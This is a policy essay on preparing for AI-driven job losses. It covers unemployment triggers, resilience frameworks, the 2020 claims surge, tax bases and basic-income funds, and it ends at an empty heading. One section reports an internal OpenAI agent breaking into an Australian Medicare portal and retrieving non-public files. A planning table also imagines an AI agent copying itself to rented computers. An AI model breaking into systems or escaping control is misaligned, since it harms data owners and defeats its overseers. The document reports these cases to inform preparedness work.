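Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* proposes federal wage insurance, and Anthropic has suggested some form of it. Wage insurance has weaknesses that wouldn't show up in a small programme. If everyone knows that the state will cover half of any pay cut, some employers may offer less. It also doesn't help people who can't find a job, or graduates who have no earlier wage to insure. The payments last two years, while the losses that Davis and von Wachter measured last up to 20. Two years may cover much of the time an older worker has left before retirement, but a 35-year-old clerk would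 bear most of the loss without help.

### A trigger at 8.5%

In past recessions, Congress usually extended unemployment benefits through emergency laws, which took time to pass and sometimes expired too early. An automatic trigger avoids the wait because legislators agree on the rule beforehand. Under a bill Senator Ron Wyden proposed in October 2026, workers could get 52 weeks of benefits when unemployment reaches 8.5%.

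Tying benefits to the unemployment rate would provide extra weeks of support when displacement does the most damage. Davis and von Wachter found the largest losses among people laid off when the rate was above 8%. If employers automate mostly during recessions, the extra weeks would also reach many of the people AI displaces.

It would miss job losses that stay within a few occupations. Take a labour force of 170 million, about the size of America's, in which 4.5% are unemployed. Assume that nobody who loses a job finds another and that they all keep looking.

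| What happens | Unemployed people | Unemployment rate | 52 weeks of benefits? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 7.65 million | 4.5% | No |
| Half of all general office clerks lose their jobs | 8.9 million | 5.2% | No |
| All 6.1 million highly exposed workers with low adaptive capacity lose their jobs | 13.75 million | 8.1% | No |
| A deep recession costs 7 million jobs across the economy | 14.65 million | 8.6% | Yes |

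Every general office clerk, secretary and payroll clerk in the country could lose their job without raising unemployment enough to set off the trigger. The actual rise would be even smaller, because some would find work and others would give up looking, and official statistics don't count those who give up as unemployed. The threshold is also high compared with what economists expect from AI. In the most severe scenario that Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner consider, AI raises unemployment by two percentage points, which would take it from 4.5% to 6.5%.

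A trigger could respond to a rise in unemployment instead of its level. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending out payments when the three-month average unemployment rate climbs half a percentage point above its low of the past year. If half the office clerks lost their jobs within a few months, the rate would rise by about 0.7 points, enough to start the payments, but the same cuts spread over four years would raise it by less than 0.2 points a year, too slowly to start them.

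Job losses would show up more clearly in unemployment rates for smaller areas. Highly exposed, low-capacity workers hold 6.9% of the jobs in the metropolitan area where their share is largest. If they all lost those jobs, local unemployment would rise from 4.5% to about 11%. But a clerk who lost the same job for the same reason in a large city with a varied economy would receive no benefits triggered by local unemployment.

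Another option is to tie extended benefits to conditions in each occupation. A state could extend benefits for office clerks once the share who use up their benefits before finding work rises well above normal. This would cover clerks wherever they lived, even if the job cuts came slowly. But it would depend on job titles that employers often record carelessly, and in a small state a single closure could change the figure for a rare occupation. It would still leave out new graduates who had hoped to become clerks.

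It may be simpler to give everyone longer benefits at all times and reserve the triggers for recessions. A state that paid 39 weeks instead of 26 wouldn't need to detect that office clerks were losing their jobs before extending their benefits. It would also pay more in ordinary years, and some people would take longer to find work. Under either rule, the office that pays the benefits must be able to handle the claims.

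### Protecting workers before the layoff

*Getting to all-of-the-above* classes insurance and retraining as *buffers*, which reduce the harm from job loss. It sorts the other possible responses into *brakes*, which slow automation to gain time; *steers*, which nudge workers and employers towards safer choices; and *shifts*, which change the role of paid work or who owns the wealth that AI produces.

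Some laws already limit the replacement of workers with AI. In 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals, and legislators in several other states have proposed similar bans for truck drivers, media workers and others. These laws can protect people who already have such jobs, but they hurt students and patients if AI could have served them well for less money. They have mostly covered occupations with a licence, an organised lobby or an obvious effect on public safety, and office clerks have none of these. Just under 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and Brookings researchers have found that the jobs most exposed to AI are the least likely to be unionised.

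Policies that steer automation often work by changing prices. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson want to change tax rules that favour buying equipment and software over hiring people. An American employer pays a 7.65% payroll tax on most wages but not on software. For a clerk earning $48,000, the tax adds $3,672 a year, bringing the employer's cost to $51,672. Abolishing it might save the clerk's job if an AI system that did the same work cost $50,000, but not if the system cost $5,000. Tax changes of this kind could therefore delay automation where people and machines cost about the same, but they would have less effect as AI got cheaper.

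Denmark combines several of these ideas. Employers there can hire and fire fairly easily, so they have little reason to keep workers they no longer need. Workers have less reason to fear losing their jobs because unemployed people get generous benefits and the state actively helps them train and find work. The system still relies on other employers having vacancies.

A shorter working week spreads the work that remains after automation across more people. If 100 clerks work 40 hours each and AI takes over a fifth of the work, their employer could dismiss 20 of them or keep all 100 on 32 hours. At the same hourly rate, however, a clerk who earned $48,000 a year would then earn $38,400. To avoid that pay cut, the employer would have to raise the hourly rate by 25%, which would create a stronger incentive to automate the remaining work.

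## Emergency planning and the readiness of public institutions

A longer benefit or a shorter working week helps people only if an office can run the scheme. A household's safety in an emergency also often depends on other people's work. A family with no stored water will still have some during a cyberattack if the water company can run its pumps by hand. A clerk with no savings can still pay the rent after a layoff if the state pays claims on time. These services may be the only protection for people who can't prepare or never get round to it.

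### What makes a society resilient

The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines resilience as the ability of a society's systems to resist shocks, absorb them, recover from them and adapt to them. For example, requiring a second proof of identity at login can help a hospital resist cyberattacks. If attackers get in, the hospital can keep its wards working by cutting off the infected part of the network, and it can rebuild its records from backups stored offline. Reporting the attack helps other hospitals adapt.

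The same scheme covers job losses, for which Bengio and colleagues suggest monitoring which occupations are at risk, paying unemployment insurance, retraining people and offering lifelong education. The evidence for retraining is mixed, so a measure's inclusion in the scheme doesn't show that it works.

Current efforts to prepare for AI-related emergencies appear uneven and largely untested. Plans for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, while software for detecting AI-generated content is at an early stage. Most examples of emergency measures come from emergencies unrelated to AI, and there is little evidence on how well these measures would work against AI-related harm.

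An institution's preparations can also fail if another institution it depends on isn't ready. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were late because airline staff couldn't get to work by road or rail. Similarly, an unemployment office with an excellent computer system couldn't get benefits to people if the banks couldn't process its payments.

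Funding for resilience is short partly because the benefits are spread widely. A company that pays for better disease monitoring also protects its competitors and their customers, so it has little reason to fund as much as is needed. The UK AI Security Institute has offered up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems, while private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, far more than the institute's grants, but resilience is only one of the causes the pledge covers.

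### Using the time before a capability spreads

Governments can restrict which AI models companies build and who may use them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that this gets harder as training gets cheaper, so society must also reduce the harm people can do with models they already have. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to a hospital's staff. The hospital can make the attempt harder by keeping staff addresses off its website (*avoidance*), require a second person's approval before anyone opens sensitive files (*defence*), and limit the damage from a successful attack with a spare records system (*remedy*).

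Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle:

1. Identify the risks and assess them.
2. Find possible responses and compare them.
3. Carry out the best ones and measure whether they worked.

They define resilience as the capacity to keep repeating this cycle. A society can get stuck at the third step even when the answer is well known. Measures against smoking, for example, came decades after people understood the harm. The people who need to act may not have heard of the solution, may lack money or staff, or may need other countries to act as well.

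The time available to prepare depends on what the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the *adaptation buffer*, the period between a capability's appearance in the most advanced models and its spread to nearly everyone. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner explains that the first model that can do something dangerous is usually expensive to build, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. Permanently preventing the capability from spreading would require monitoring more and more people. She would use the buffer to strengthen defences, for example by fixing vulnerable software or stockpiling protective equipment.

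Suppose tests show that a new model can break into the control systems of water companies, and that free models will probably match it in 12 months. If the companies need 18 months to replace those systems, they will be exposed for six months. Developers could delay the free models by three months, and better forecasting could have given four months' more warning. Together these would give the companies 19 months, just enough time to replace the systems.

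Toner doesn't promise that this will work. She is pessimistic about society's chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, and even more pessimistic about AI systems that escape human control. The buffer would also do little to protect jobs, because employers can rent the best model on the day it comes out, while criminals may have to wait for a free one. The time firms take to reorganise is what delays job losses.

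### Scoring a country

A government needs to know where it is weak to decide what to fix first. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing measurable signs of a country's exposure and its ability to respond. It tests this approach on Australia for two dangers, cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks, using published data.

| Concept | Meaning | An Australian result |
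| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerability | Background conditions that make a country easier to harm | 30.5% of businesses with ten or more employees had cyberattacks, against an average of 19.5% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries |
| Coping capacity | Means of responding and recovering straight after a shock | A national centre takes reports of cyberattacks at all hours |
| Adaptive capacity | Longer-term measures that reduce future risk | Only 15% of government bodies met the required cybersecurity practices in 2024 |

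The results were hard to interpret because Gandhi and colleagues had no agreed standard for a resilient country and hadn't scored any others, so they didn't give Australia an overall mark. They did identify weak spots, such as government cybersecurity. They also found no documented government use of AI incident databases, which suggested that officials might not have a clear view of AI failures.

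Companies also affect a country's resilience, since a government can't switch off an AI agent if the supplier didn't build in a way to do so. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) therefore adapts the framework to companies that supply agents. Its 16 indicators include how much an agent may do without approval, whether people can stop it quickly, and whether the company publicly reports failures.

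Simons and colleagues tested it on 21 public documents from Microsoft. Coverage was strongest where resilience also helps sell products, as with security tools and ways of verifying an agent's identity. It was weaker on duties to shut agents down, help for people harmed by agents, and disclosure of incidents. They could assess only what Microsoft had published, so the company may do more than its documents describe, or may not do everything they promise.

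### Planning without a forecast

A government that prepares for the dangers it ranks as most likely can be unprepared for a different one. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for a disease spread by people without symptoms, as COVID-19 was. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead working out what the government must be able to do in many different crises, without estimating how likely each one is.

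A planner using their method first collects scenarios that differ as much as possible. For AI-assisted cyberattacks, for example, the planner combines the answers to three yes-or-no questions: whether somebody intended the harm, whether only a few people have the capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. This gives eight kinds of crisis. The planner then lists capabilities, each made up of an action and its target, such as containing a model that is already in use.

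For each scenario, raters judge whether a capability is relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time and whether the response would fail without it. They also rate how effective it would be and what harm using it might do to others. Here is a simplified example with invented ratings:

| Capability | Cyberattack stops card payments | AI agent copies itself to rented computers | Mass layoffs within a year |
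| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put one agency in charge | Helps | Essential | Helps |
| Shut down rented computers | Little use | Essential | No use |
| Pay millions of people quickly | Helps | Little use | Essential |

A government that wants measures useful in most crises would first decide which agency is in charge. One that mainly fears an escaped AI would also need the power to shut down computers, though this would not help with layoffs.

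Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of their 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings for each, so their results are tentative. They judged that 12 of the 13 would need advance preparation. Some scenarios in which people lose control of an AI required as many as 12 capabilities at once, so a government that had most of them might still fail. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities. One step towards these, choosing a lead agency, costs little and doesn't require agreement about when AGI will arrive.

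The pilot covers biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control and the concentration of power. Neither it nor the trial of the national framework in Australia covers mass unemployment, so a government could do well on both and still be unable to support large numbers of unemployed people financially.

### Whether good scores lead to good results

Before COVID-19, the Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, rated 195 countries' preparedness for outbreaks, including their laboratories, emergency plans and hospital capacity. The United States ranked first, with 83.5 out of 100, and the United Kingdom second. By the end of 2021, the United States had reported more than 800,000 COVID-19 deaths, the most of any country, while New Zealand, ranked 35th, had reported about 50. Comparing these two countries proves little, since New Zealand is small and surrounded by sea, but Aitken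 and colleagues (2020) found that higher-scoring countries generally reported more cases and deaths.

Comparing countries by reported COVID-19 deaths is unfair to those with high scores. They tend to have older populations, who were at far greater risk, and they tested more people, so they missed fewer deaths. In 2023 Ledesma and colleagues compared countries by excess deaths, meaning deaths above the expected number, and adjusted for age. On this measure, countries with higher scores tended to do better. The index therefore seems to measure something useful, though the United States still did much worse than its score suggested.

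However, a 2022 study in *The Lancet* by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators found no meaningful link between countries' preparedness scores and their infections or death rates. It estimated both outcomes for 177 countries, allowing for age and unrecorded infections. The two studies used different outcomes and periods, and the scores may better reflect a country's ability to treat the sick than its ability to stop infections. A high score seems to be weak evidence of readiness.

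Trust had a clearer link with infections. The Lancet study found fewer infections where people trusted their government, and fewer still where they trusted one another. If the link is causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have cut infections worldwide by about 13%, and doing the same for trust between people would have cut them by about 40%. These figures are best read as rough upper estimates, because trust may partly reflect other things that protect a country, such as low corruption. Still, a quarantine works only if people follow it, and many will not if they think the authorities are lying or their neighbours are cheating.

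This is a problem for frameworks that assess readiness for AI. Gandhi and colleagues took many of Australia's biological scores from the same health index, and their prototype contains no direct measure of trust. An instruction to stop using a compromised AI model would probably face the same difficulty as a quarantine, especially since few Americans trust the heads of AI companies.

### When success looks like a false alarm

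Successful preparation can be hard to distinguish from unnecessary preparation. Many computer programs of the 20th century stored years as two digits, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. A bank might calculate a century of interest, or a hospital might get a patient's age wrong. Governments and companies spent years finding and correcting such programs, and the US Commerce Department estimated the cost at about $100 billion for the United States alone. Little went wrong on January 1, 2000, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax.

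The sceptics had a reasonable argument, since Italy and Russia had spent much less and also avoided disaster. But those countries relied less on old computer systems, and they could use software that manufacturers had already corrected for American and British customers. Some of the American money was surely wasted, but the absence of disaster doesn't show how much.

The systems themselves provide better evidence. Engineers set the clocks forward on test machines, watched programs fail, repaired the programs and ran the test again. Some programs went unrepaired. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women for several months in 2000, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome.

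If a government strengthens its water systems to prepare for AI and no attack succeeds, voters may think it wasted the money, as many did after the Y2K repairs. Regular tests with public results would at least show whether the work fixed anything. AI planners have a harder task, though, because the programmers of 1999 knew exactly when the problem would occur and how to correct it.

### The unemployment offices of 2020

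American unemployment offices were much less prepared for the pandemic than banks had been for the year 2000. New claims rose from fewer than 300,000 a week in mid-March 2020 to more than six million within three weeks. The office in the earlier example, built to handle five times its usual number of claims, would still have been overwhelmed.

Telephone lines jammed and websites crashed. New Jersey's governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959 that the state's benefit system still used. Florida's auditors had reported faults in its online system before the pandemic, and in April the state resorted to paper forms. Officials already knew about the weaknesses, so these were failures to carry out the third step of the adaptation cycle.

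The old computers also limited what Congress could do. Some legislators wanted to replace each worker's lost wage in full, but many states couldn't calculate an individual supplement quickly. Congress therefore added $600 a week to everyone's benefit, which left many low-paid workers with more than they had earned in their jobs. It also created a new benefit for self-employed people, which many states took weeks to start paying. The rush to pay people contributed to fraud, which the Government Accountability Office later estimated at between $100 billion and $135 billion across the pandemic unemployment programmes.

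Britain did better with its furlough scheme, which paid most of the wages of workers whose employers had no work for them. The tax authority opened it for claims on April 20, 2020, a month after the government announced it, and paid employers within about six working days. It could do so because employers already reported every worker's pay to it electronically. The scheme missed some people who had just changed jobs, but it shows how much ordinary tax records can help in an emergency nobody planned for.

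The surge in unemployment claims in 2020 is probably the most useful historical case for AI, because the emergency itself was mass loss of work. An automatic trigger for benefits would have saved Congress some time, but it wouldn't have helped state unemployment offices answer their calls. A state can test beforehand whether its office would cope by running a practice day with millions of made-up claims, including simulated fraud and claims from people with several employers.

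### Encryption: a replacement ready in advance

In December 2026, preparation for quantum computers turned out to help against another threat. Much of the encryption that protects bank transfers and private messages relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time, but future quantum computers might solve some of them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology therefore began looking for replacement encryption methods in 2016 and published its first three *post-quantum* standards in August 2024.

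On December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that, while testing unreleased AI models, both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use. The post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and do not share these weaknesses, so nobody had to repeat the eight-year search for replacements.

The companies also made good use of the adaptation buffer by telling the US government before the public, withholding their methods and restricting access to the findings. Three days before the announcement, American, British and Australian agencies had called for a faster move to the new standards, according to *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026). In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies, including Amazon,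 Apple and Google, backed the American guidance.

But a published standard protects people only once engineers install it. Even Anthropic and OpenAI had expected this to take several more years, and they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Some damage may be irreversible. The National Security Agency warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages, which they could read later if they broke the encryption. It also warned that some equipment on sale today may never be possible to secure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*).

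The new encryption standards could also prove weak, so Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, measures readiness by the ability to change methods quickly. A bank that can replace its encryption in a week is better prepared than one that has the newest method but would need five years to change it.

### Medicare: a warning that took three months

The Australian government fared much worse that year. On June 19, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent retrieved both public and non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

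Documents that the government later released to parliament, described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), show where the time went:

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the previous event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent breaks into the portal | June 19 | |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | By August 12 | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | September 10 | 29 |
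| The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learn of it | September 19 | 9 |

OpenAI accounted for 83 of the 92 days. It discovered the breach only when it reviewed billions of past agent runs, then emailed its warning to an inbox for public tip-offs. Staff at Services Australia saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check. The agency had a 24-hour security centre, but OpenAI hadn't sent the warning there, so an agreed telephone number would have helped more than another strategy document.

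A year earlier, the trial assessment of Australia had identified weak government cybersecurity and little visibility of AI failures. This is encouraging evidence for the framework, but one correct warning could be luck, and a national figure can't show whether Services Australia itself fell short. The assessment also recorded that an international cybersecurity index placed Australia in its top group.

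The breach also exposes a gap in the idea of an adaptation buffer, which is supposed to give governments time to prepare while a dangerous capability is still limited to a few responsible companies. In this case, the harm came from one of those companies during testing, and the people who needed to prepare didn't know the buffer period had begun.

### Who would be in charge

Several governments now have offices that study advanced AI, and some require companies to report serious incidents. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a report is useful only if whoever receives it can find the cause, contain the problem and repair the damage.

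| Government | Office with a role in advanced AI | Reporting of serious incidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | AI Office | Companies that sign its code of practice agree to report to the office |
| United States, federal | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No general duty |
| California | Office of Emergency Services receives the reports | Required since January 2026, within 15 days |
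| New York | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Required from January 2027, within 72 hours |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | No general duty specific to AI |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | No general duty specific to AI; the government plans AI safety legislation in 2027 |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the two American state deadlines. Neither would have guaranteed Australia an earlier warning, because the reports go to officials in California and New York. A deadline also can't make a company discover its own incident sooner, and discovery took most of the time in the Medicare case. The European Union has a wider reporting duty for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, but a July 2026 amendment postponed its rules for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review.

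Exercises are rarer. The US cybersecurity agency CISA ran two in 2024, in which officials and companies talked through an attack involving AI. Britain tested all 23 of its national response capabilities in 2026 and, for the first time, had a team look for flaws in the results. But Mengesha and colleagues found that nobody was responsible for working out which capabilities an AI crisis would require across departments. The national risk assessment behind Britain's planning also leaves out new risks more than two years away, so it could exclude AGI until shortly before it arrives.

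Schools have some relevant experience from 2020, when most had to teach remotely, and many can still reach every parent by text message and feed pupils during a disruption. They are less prepared for AI itself. In a 2025 survey by RAND, a research organisation, 45% of American school principals reported having a school or district policy or guidance on AI, and more than 80% of students said teachers had not explicitly taught them how to use it for schoolwork. Even good guidance on homework wouldn't help a school take attendance or pay its staff if its software failed.

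Many employers have plans for computer failures, but those plans can depend on the same few suppliers. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted Australian banks, airlines, police and media, and cost more than A$1 billion. A firm that gives its accounts, customer service and scheduling to one AI model runs a similar risk, and it may no longer employ anyone who can do the work by hand.

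Fewer employers have a plan for the people whom AI replaces. US federal law generally requires firms with 100 or more employees to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff or plant closure, and since 2025 New York has asked firms giving notice whether automation is among the reasons. Sixty days is enough time for a job centre to visit the workplace and help people prepare their claims. The federal law does not entitle a bookkeeper at a firm of 20 people to any notice.

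## Paying incomes when wages no longer do

Helping people find their next job won't be enough if labour's share of national income falls very far, because most people will then need an income that doesn't depend on work. Governments are the obvious source, but they raise much of their money by taxing the wages that would be disappearing.

### How much revenue comes from work

In the average OECD country, social security contributions brought in 25.5% of tax revenue in 2023, according to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025*. Employers and workers pay these mainly on wages. Personal income tax brought in another 23.7%, and in 24 of the 29 countries for which the OECD had a breakdown, at least 60% of it came from employees' pay. If the typical share is 70%, taxes on work supply about 42% of all revenue. Corporate income tax supplies 11.9%. Value-added tax (VAT), a tax on consumption, supplies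 20.5%, but households pay much of that out of wages too.

US tax revenue also depends heavily on pay. In 2023, individual income taxes made up 39.9% of it and social insurance taxes 24%, compared with 8.3% for corporate income taxes, according to the Tax Foundation's *US tax revenue by tax type*.

The earlier example of the island shows what could happen to this revenue. When machine work costs $40 an hour, the island's workers earn $3,000 in total, and a 30% tax on wages raises $900. When it costs $4, they earn $400 and the same tax raises $120. But the island's output has grown from $6,000 to $45,000, so a 2% tax on output would raise the same $900 as the wage tax once did.

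Raising the tax on wages wouldn't help for long. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out the most that a labour tax could ever raise, as a share of output:

s / (1 + εs)

Here s is the labour share and ε measures how much people cut their hours when they keep less of their pay. If ε is 0.5, a tax on wages can raise at most 46% of output when the labour share is 60%, and that requires a tax rate of 77%. The maximum falls to 9.5% of output at a labour share of 10%, and to about 1% at a labour share of 1%. American taxes of all kinds now come to roughly 25% of output.

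The squeeze could begin well before that. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models modest automation in the European Union, with machines taking over another 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services. Output grows by 12%, but the budget deficit widens by nearly 1% of output because income shifts from heavily taxed wages to lightly taxed capital. The wider deficit assumes that people want more healthcare and education as they get richer, and that governments provide them. If governments kept services at their present size, the deficit would instead shrink by 1.5% of output. The model has no unemployment, so it leaves out the extra benefits governments would probably be paying.

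### What else a government could tax

Korinek and Lockwood would start by taxing consumption. A permanent 25% tax on everything people buy has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages combined with a one-time 20% levy on everything people already own. Because of the levy on wealth, the tax still raises money when wages disappear, since an owner who lives on dividends pays it when buying a car. They estimate that a consumption tax would need a rate of about 37.5% to replace all American taxes, so a $100 purchase would cost $137.50. At rates like that, more people would buy off the books or do things for themselves. The tax also falls hard on poor households, who spend nearly all their money, unless the government returns some of the revenue in equal payments to everyone.

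As income shifts from wages to capital, governments could tax *capital income*, but some of that income is needed to persuade people to invest. If an investor needs a 6% return to build a data centre and expects 20%, a tax could take most of the other 14 points, which economists call *rent*, without stopping the project. But tax officials don't know what return an investor needs, and a 20% return may be compensation for a high risk of failure. Capital can also move abroad. Korinek and Lockwood therefore give taxes on ordinary returns only a supporting role while people are still the main consumers.

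A tax on computing can work as a tax on capital or a tax on consumption. An annual charge on AI chips is a tax on capital and discourages firms from installing them. A charge on the tokens (the small units of text that AI models process) in a family's chatbot subscription is a tax on consumption. Korinek and Lockwood prefer the token charge and would exempt business use, so a hospital wouldn't pay extra for reading scans with AI. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, doubt that token taxes would last. In their model, the scarce resource in a fully automated economy is hardware, such as computers and robots, so AI software's share of total income shrinks towards zero.

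*Land* is the tax base economists like most, because nobody can move it abroad or produce less of it. On the island, when machine work costs $4, landowners collect $22,500. A 20% tax on that would give each of the 100 workers $45, more than ten times the wage. A real government would have to value the land separately from the buildings on it, which takes years and is much easier to set up before anyone depends on the valuations. A retired couple in an expensive city might also owe a large bill and have no cash to pay it.

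Even a consumption tax fails if the people or AI systems that own most of the economy hardly consume. A few owners who already have all they want might reinvest nearly everything. Korinek and Lockwood compare the AI industry to a growing tree, with the public deciding how much to harvest each year. In their simplest model, the best tax is about 4% of AI capital a year, equal to the rate at which people discount the future. Under different assumptions about people's preferences it is nearer 11%, so the 4% figure is best taken as an illustration. Korinek has an unpaid seat on an advisory council of Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis.

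### Basic income, a public fund or a personal stake

A government with enough revenue could pay everyone a *basic income*. It could also build a *public wealth fund* that pays each person a dividend, or give each person an *ownership stake*, an idea economists call universal basic capital.

| | Basic income | Public wealth fund | Ownership stakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where the money comes from | This year's taxes | Returns on assets the public bought or received earlier | Profits of the companies people part-own |
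| Who controls it | The legislature | A public board or ministry | Each person, or a trustee acting for them |
| How people could lose it | A budget vote, or a payment that doesn't keep up with growth | The government keeps the fund but cuts the dividend, or spends the fund | People sell, companies stop paying dividends, or the state cancels the stakes |

A basic income is the quickest to start because it needs only tax revenue, a list of everyone entitled to it and a way to pay them, not a fund. The list can be hard to complete. In 2020 the American tax agency sent most of its pandemic payments within weeks, but many of the poorest people didn't file tax returns, and some had to register before they got anything.

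The weakness of a basic income is that it can fall behind average income over time. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, output growth settles at 18% a year. At that rate, a payment that only kept up with prices would buy the same groceries after ten years, while average income would have grown fivefold. Growiec and colleagues would tie the payment to total income from capital, but they expect capital owners to lobby against that.

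A fund or a stake needs no such rule, because its income rises with profits. Korinek and Lockwood value this as insurance, since the returns should be large if AI takes over the economy, just when wages no longer provide an income. If AI falls short of expectations, the returns are modest, but most people still have wages.

The government also has to acquire the assets. It can buy shares with tax money or require companies to hand some over. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of tax proposals, describes one from Bearer-Friend and Polcz under which AI companies would pay a tax in their own shares. A company worth $1 trillion could give the public a 2% stake, worth $20 billion, without paying any cash, though its other shareholders would each own slightly less of the company. Companies could also voluntarily promise to share exceptional profits, an arrangement known as a *windfall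 clause*, and would give up little by promising this while the profits are hypothetical.

Alaska shows how a government can keep a fund and cut the dividend. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from the earnings of a fund built from oil revenue. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but not the payment. In 2016, after oil revenue had collapsed, the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and each resident got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled the next year that the dividend has to compete with other state programs for money in the annual budget.

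Personal stakes seem harder for a government to take back, since each person can point to their own, but easier for people to lose by selling them. Russia gave every citizen a privatisation voucher in 1992, and many who needed money sold theirs cheaply to buyers who ended up with much of the country's industry. Growiec and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't be able to sell or accumulate such stakes. Under that rule, a family with a medical emergency couldn't sell either, so in practice the stake would be an income for life, much like the dividend from a public fund.

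The best arrangement is probably a small basic income that can start at once, combined with a fund that covers more of the cost as it grows. A government that no longer needs its citizens' work or votes could still break any of these promises.

### A fund that pays $10,000 a year

How large would an American fund have to be to pay every adult $10,000 a year? If it earns 4% a year after inflation and pays all of that out, it needs

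$10,000 ÷ 0.04 = $250,000 per adult

The United States has about 270 million adults, so the fund would have to own $67.5 trillion in assets. That is 38% of the combined net worth of American households, which the Federal Reserve estimated at about $176 trillion in mid-2025.

Norway has the largest fund of this kind, which it has built from oil and gas revenue since 1996. The fund held 22,014 billion kroner on September 30, 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026), or about $2.3 trillion according to Jornal Económico's *Noruega* (2026). The American fund would be 29 times as large. But Norway has only about 4.5 million adults, so its fund comes to roughly $510,000 per adult. At a 4% return, it could pay each of them about $20,000 a year indefinitely, but Norway's government puts the money into its ordinary budget instead.

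A small country with a lot of oil can build such a fund over thirty years. Building one without oil would be slow. If the United States put 2% of its output into a fund every year, starting with about $620 billion, the fund would take 37 years to reach $67.5 trillion, assuming the economy grew by 2% a year and the fund earned 4%. The first year's contribution would be 12% of federal revenue, which was $5.2 trillion in fiscal 2025 according to CRFB's *12-Month Deficit Totals $1.7 Trillion, Debt Approaches 100% of GDP*.

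Growth changes the answer in two opposite ways. If AI raised growth to 10% a year and the fund's return to 12%, the fund would reach its target in 19 years instead of 37. By then, though, output would be six times as large, and $10,000 would look about as generous beside other people's incomes as $1,600 does today. For the dividend to keep pace with the economy, the fund has to reinvest part of its return, and the sum it needs becomes

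first year's dividend ÷ (return − growth rate of the dividend)

| Real return | Yearly growth of the dividend | Fund per adult | Whole fund | Compared with household net worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 0% | $250,000 | $67.5 trillion | 38% |
| 4% | 2% | $500,000 | $135 trillion | 77% |
| 12% | 0% | $83,000 | $22.5 trillion | 13% |
| 12% | 10% | $500,000 | $135 trillion | 77% |

Whether the fund is affordable depends on how far the return exceeds growth, not just on how high the return is. Nobody knows what that gap would be after AGI.

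A fund therefore makes the most sense if the government buys early. A fund of $25,000 per adult would cost $6.75 trillion, more than a year of federal revenue, and would pay each adult only $1,000 a year at first. If AGI then multiplied the fund's value tenfold, the low end of MacAskill and Davidson's range, it could pay the full $10,000. Buying the same shares after that boom would cost ten times as much. If AGI never came, people would still get the $1,000. But a government that buys early might pick the wrong companies, or pay prices that already reflect the expected boom.

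Fund values also fluctuate. Norway's fund returned 9.4% in the first half of 2026, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Positive return on the fund's investments* (2026). It then lost 278 billion kroner on its investments in the third quarter, about $6,500 per Norwegian adult. People who live on a dividend need one based on an average over several years.

Paying the $10,000 out of taxes would cost $2.7 trillion a year, just over half of present federal revenue and about 9% of American output. In an economy five times as large, it would be less than 2% of output. A basic income that looks unaffordable during the transition could be cheap afterwards if the government finds a way to tax the new output.

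### OpenAI's proposals

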